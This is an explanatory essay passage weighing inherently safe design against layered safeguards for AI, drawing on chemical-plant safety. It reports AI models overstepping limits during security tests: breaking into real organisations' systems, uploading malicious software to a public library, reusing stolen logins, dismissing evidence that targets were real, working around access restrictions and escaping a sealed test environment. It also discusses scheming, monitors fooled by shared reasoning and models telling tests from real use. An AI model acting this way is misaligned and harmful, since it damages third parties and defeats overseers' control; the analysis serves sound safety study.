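Recklessness contributed to a series of incidents that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in 2026. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into the real computer systems of three organisations during security tests. The company found a fourth incident in August. In each test, the model had to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

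In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Network isolation was the safeguard that failed. It was meant to be passive, but it worked only if someone configured it correctly, and nobody had made sure of that. Relief valves have the same weakness, since a maintenance worker can disable one by leaving the valve beside it shut. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had relied largely on this single layer of defence.

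The other layers were missing or weak. Anthropic had turned off the classifiers that screen its released models, as is standard in such tests, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It later found that the classifiers on one released model would have blocked all three original incidents. The prompts did not say which systems were off limits. They also said that the models had no internet access instead of instructing them to stay off the internet, which would still have applied if they turned out to have access.

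The models' own judgement was not a reliable safeguard. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and thought the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after finding that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that it was not a simulation, the model carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped during its test once it realised its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

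Anthropic first responded with safeguards from the lower three rows of the table. As a passive safeguard, it moved its riskiest internal tests into stronger isolation. As an active one, it built a classifier that detects attempts to escape from a test, blocks the action before it happens and alerts a person. As procedural safeguards, it asked outside testers to check the isolation before every test and to state in the prompt what was off limits.

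Anthropic's experiments also showed how two of these layers could fail together. Anthropic tested a separate monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a task. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. This is a common-cause failure, since the same mistaken reasoning would have defeated both the model's restraint and the monitor. A blocked or missing connection would not fail this way, because it does not depend on the model's reasoning.

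Blocking a connection can also fail. Anthropic noted that OpenAI's models had escaped from a properly sealed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. A capable model, unlike petrol behind a containment wall, may look for flaws in its isolation, and in that case having no connection is much safer than blocking one.

Some incidents happen where there is no barrier that could fail. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately left internet access on in its tests of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Better configuration would not have helped, because the connection was working as intended. The institute no longer provides internet access as standard in these tests.

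In October Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Among other things, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic judged these cases much less severe than the earlier ones. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

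This is the closest Anthropic came to an inherent safeguard. The company removed the connection but left the models' hacking ability alone, because many of the tests were meant to measure it. Whether the change counts as inherent or passive depends on whether the connection is gone or only blocked, and the company can reverse it at any time. The change also covers only Anthropic's own evaluations. Customers want models that can use the web, so for them the company still relies on classifiers and the model's own behaviour.

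## The case for relying on added safeguards and procedures in AI

People who favour added safeguards think that many dangerous AI capabilities cannot be removed without removing what customers want. A chemist can sometimes find a safer reaction that makes the same substance, but a company whose customers want a model that can use the web cannot make it safe by taking away web access. Nobody can inspect a trained model and confirm that a capability is gone, and if one developer leaves a capability out, another may well supply it. On this view, developers do better to surround a capable model with safeguards that engineers can test separately, adapt to each use and repair quickly when they fail.

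### Limits that engineers can check

*AI Guardrails*, a white paper by University of York safety engineers John McDermid, Kester Clegg, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli, ranks AI risk controls in five levels and seems to reverse the chemical engineers' order. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) announced it on 20 December. Conventional engineered limits outside the model come first and changes inside the model come fourth, because engineers can check an outside limit.

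Their examples include a drone, a chatbot that sorts patients by urgency, and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An ordinary program outside the drone's model could reject any command to leave a permitted area. The chatbot could have a fixed rule that transfers patients to a nurse if they report chest pain, and the sepsis system could have a cap on the dose it recommends. Engineers can test all these limits without knowing how the model reached its answer. They could also retrain the sepsis system to prefer cautious doses, but then they would have to judge its caution from a sample of cases and hope that it behaved the same way with the next patient.

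The York engineers were unsure whether their third and fourth levels were in the right order. Their ranking is therefore more useful for deciding where to start than for deciding exactly how low to place changes inside the model.

In the companion paper *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain why claims about the inside of a model are hard to check. A developer who says a model cannot cause a disaster usually relies on experts who tried and failed to make it do something dangerous, so the strength of the evidence depends on how good those experts are. McDermid et al. doubt that such evidence can be strong without a full understanding of how the model works, which they consider unrealistic even for simple general-purpose models. By contrast, a plant manager who claims to have no methyl isocyanate can show an inspector the empty tank.

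The conflict with Kletz is smaller than it looks. He ranked avoiding hazards first, and a sepsis system that has learned to be cautious can still recommend a lethal dose. Like refusal training, its caution has to work every time, so Kletz would have had no reason to rank it first. He might also have approved of some outside limits. A drone is inherently safer if its motor is too weak to reach a dangerous speed, whereas a program that monitors the speed and cuts the power is an active safeguard.

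Training can still greatly reduce a risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Training the model to reason about safety rules before answering cut the rate of scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. The developer then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, a decision that would not arise if the model were incapable of scheming.

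The two rankings do disagree about data filtering. Filtering changes the model, but it does this by leaving knowledge out, which is what Kletz wanted. The York argument about checking partly holds here, because developers have to test a filtered model to find out what it has learned anyway. But they can also inspect the filter and the documents it removed, and that evidence does not depend on the model's behaviour.

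Outside limits can also be hard to check. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driver-assistance system meant only for freeways, in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a freeway, but detecting fog may take computer vision, which also makes mistakes. The problem is worse for a general-purpose chatbot, because no simple instrument can measure whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. The outside safeguard is therefore usually another AI model. The York ranking is most convincing for systems whose output is a dose or a flight path, which an ordinary program can check against a numerical limit.

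Habli's later work with Feakins and Morgan follows the traditional order. They call eliminating hazards the "first line of defence" and turn to reducing risk where that is impossible. They also criticise AI developers for concentrating on tests just before release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because they didn't crash in tests. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, the York centre has also published a method for arguing that an AI system is safe as a whole, including the people and organisations around it. This work does not support building a model first and considering safeguards afterwards.

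Feakins and colleagues think that knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons cannot be "completely designed out", because the training data is too large. They are probably right that it can't all be removed. But O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed enough biology to matter and needed few extra resources, so the size of the data is a weak reason not to try.

### When the capability is the product

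A general-purpose model has to know a great deal to be useful, just as petrol has to burn. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts helped to produce, states that models are useful "precisely because" they acquire a broad range of knowledge and capabilities. For example, an explanation of the weaknesses in a country's defences against biological attack could help an official fix them or an attacker exploit them. Making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge therefore also removes some of that knowledge's good uses.

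The same capability can also be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. Google DeepMind's safety framework treats a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself as a possible source of severe harm. McDermid and colleagues reply that such a model might only produce pictures of cats, or might search for signs of cancer. In their view, nobody can judge the benefit or the risk without knowing how people will use the model.

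A humanoid robot needs different safeguards in a care home than in a factory. In the care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit its force. In the factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they approach. The manufacturer could not choose the right safeguards without knowing where the robot would be used. A developer whose model will end up in thousands of products knows even less about where it will be used, which is a good argument for leaving some safeguards to the companies that use it.

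But some capabilities are easier to separate than others. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out knowledge related to biological threats without harming their models' other abilities, and few people who use an assistant to write letters or plan holidays would miss that knowledge. Computer security is much harder to separate, because programmers who want to repair a flaw and attackers who want to exploit it both need a model that can find it. The argument from usefulness is therefore strong for hacking but weak for the more specialised parts of virology, so it does not justify keeping every dangerous capability.

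Companies also prefer added safeguards because inherently safer designs can require them to give up more performance. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up to make a system safe, usually some of its performance. Building only AI as weak as that of 2010 would prevent a catastrophe, but the safety tax would be so high that many developers would refuse to do it. They expect a milder version of this problem with Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. It would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so a company that chose it would risk falling behind.

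Developers are less likely to use a safe design if it has a high safety tax, meaning the added expense or lost performance that comes with making a system safer, and the design can't prevent accidents if nobody uses it. But a lower tax doesn't make other safeguards adequate. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to build systems like Scientist AI because they face less commercial pressure.

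### If other developers build it anyway

A chemical plant can reduce its stock without reducing the total hazard by much. Suppose it stops storing chlorine and has a supplier deliver a little every day. The plant's neighbours are safer, but the supplier now keeps the chlorine and more lorries carry it through the towns in between. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how well the supplier stores it, how many people live nearby and how safe the roads are.

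A developer that leaves out a dangerous capability may have even less effect, because its competitors can build the capability for their own reasons. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how quickly open-weight models, which can be downloaded, catch up with the best closed models, which companies offer to the public but keep on their own computers. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

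These figures measure general ability, and an open-weight model could match a closed one overall while knowing much less about biology. They also exclude unreleased models. Still, they suggest that if only one company left a capability out, an open-weight model might offer it within months.

This is a serious objection to restraint by a single developer, but it also applies to added safeguards. A classifier that blocks requests about weapons on one company's service does not stop people from using another's. The objection favours added safeguards only because they usually require the developer to give up less. A company may accept a small loss of usefulness, but not a large one, for a small reduction in the world's total risk.

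Restraint also matters more for some developers than for others. The leading company decides whether a new capability is publicly available for the first few months, and if it holds back, defenders can use that time to repair software or prepare treatments. Open-weight developers cannot recall a model or stop users from removing its safeguards, so leaving a capability out may be the only lasting protection.

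Bengio and colleagues describe one way to judge such releases, by how much risk a new model adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. They warn that small additions can accumulate. Each developer might truthfully say that its own model added little risk, even if all the models together added a lot. Chemical companies could make the same excuse about the chemicals they store, which is one reason governments regulate whole industries.

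### Layers against an intelligent opponent

The case for added safeguards depends heavily on layers making up for each other's weaknesses. As in a chemical plant, this works only if the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai calculate that ten safety techniques that each fail 1 time in 10 would all fail 1 time in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but 1 time in 10 if they all failed in the same circumstances.

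Safeguards are less reliable against attackers, who can try again after failing. If a safeguard has a 99 percent chance of stopping each attempt, independent of the others, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers can improve their odds by learning from their failures.

Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on leading models have become less successful but still work at a high rate. One project collected over 60,000 successful attacks on them. McDermid and colleagues point out that traditional safety engineers may aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, whereas attackers sometimes defeat AI safeguards in tens of percent of attempts. These rates are not directly comparable, because the first is per hour of normal operation and the second is per deliberate attack, and many successful attacks produce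 nothing harmful. But the gap is so large that any claim of one-in-a-million safety against attackers is hard to believe.

Unlike fixed designs, added safeguards can respond to attacks. A company that monitors its service can notice repeated attempts, close the account and strengthen whatever the attacker got past. An attacker who loses access after five attempts never gets to make 100. This works only while the company controls the model.

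The model itself may also work against the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a safeguard that works in a test may be less effective afterwards. Similarly, if developers train a model to score well on a monitor, it may learn to do so without behaving any better. Pressure gauges don't have this problem because the liquid in a tank doesn't adapt to the gauge.

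An AI model used to guard another may also share its weaknesses. McDermid and colleagues expect two models trained on the same data to have similar limitations, and they have the same worry about a guard adapted from a copy of the model it guards. They find it hard to see how an AI guard could be reliable unless it is a different model trained on different data. Anthropic's monitor, which accepted the same mistaken reasoning as the model it was checking, shows that the worry is realistic.

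Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses among seven techniques for making AI behave as intended by checking each against seven conditions that might defeat it, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that pretends to share its developers' aims. The three techniques that are easiest to add to current training, including learning from human ratings, shared almost all their weaknesses. The analysis was theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, so it gives stronger evidence that shared weaknesses are worth studying than that any particular pair of techniques will fail together.

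They left out monitoring and government controls, but thought these safeguards promising because they work so differently from training. This difference is the best reply to the problem of shared weaknesses. A second classifier built like the first may add very little, whereas restrictions on buying the materials for a biological weapon still work if every AI safeguard has failed. Bengio and colleagues include such restrictions among the layers of defence.

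Human reviewers also differ from an AI guard, but they tend to trust automated systems too much, and no staff could check every answer in a chat service with millions of users. Human approval is more practical for rare, serious decisions, such as a medical treatment or a large payment, where the reviewer has time to think and the authority to refuse.

### How current guidance treats the question

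Bengio and colleagues describe defence in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection, as a way to manage AI risks. They compare it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against an infectious disease. Their report makes no policy recommendations and lists its examples of risk-reduction measures alphabetically instead of ranking them. It does call making the model safer "a first line of defence" and external safeguards a second. But the first line includes both filtering the data and training the model to refuse, which would fall at different levels of the chemical engineers' hierarchy.

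The National Academies take a similar position on AI in cars, medical devices and other systems whose failure could kill people. They write that designs may combine inherently safe elements, active or passive safeguards, and predictable human interaction, without saying which to try first. They also warn that familiar tools such as backup components and human oversight will not be enough against deliberate attacks on machine learning. On one widely used test, the best image-recognition systems had not risen much above 70 percent accuracy under attack.

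Companies' safety frameworks often start with added safeguards. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, OpenAI required safeguards once a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier. If a model could open new routes, OpenAI would halt development until its safeguards met a higher standard. Meta's framework also called for stopping development only at its most serious level of risk. A chemical engineer following Kletz would first have asked whether the company needed the dangerous capability.

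Ziosi and colleagues prefer Guide 51, which puts inherently safe design first. They warn that new practices in frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it. They treat this as an open problem and do not propose a solution.
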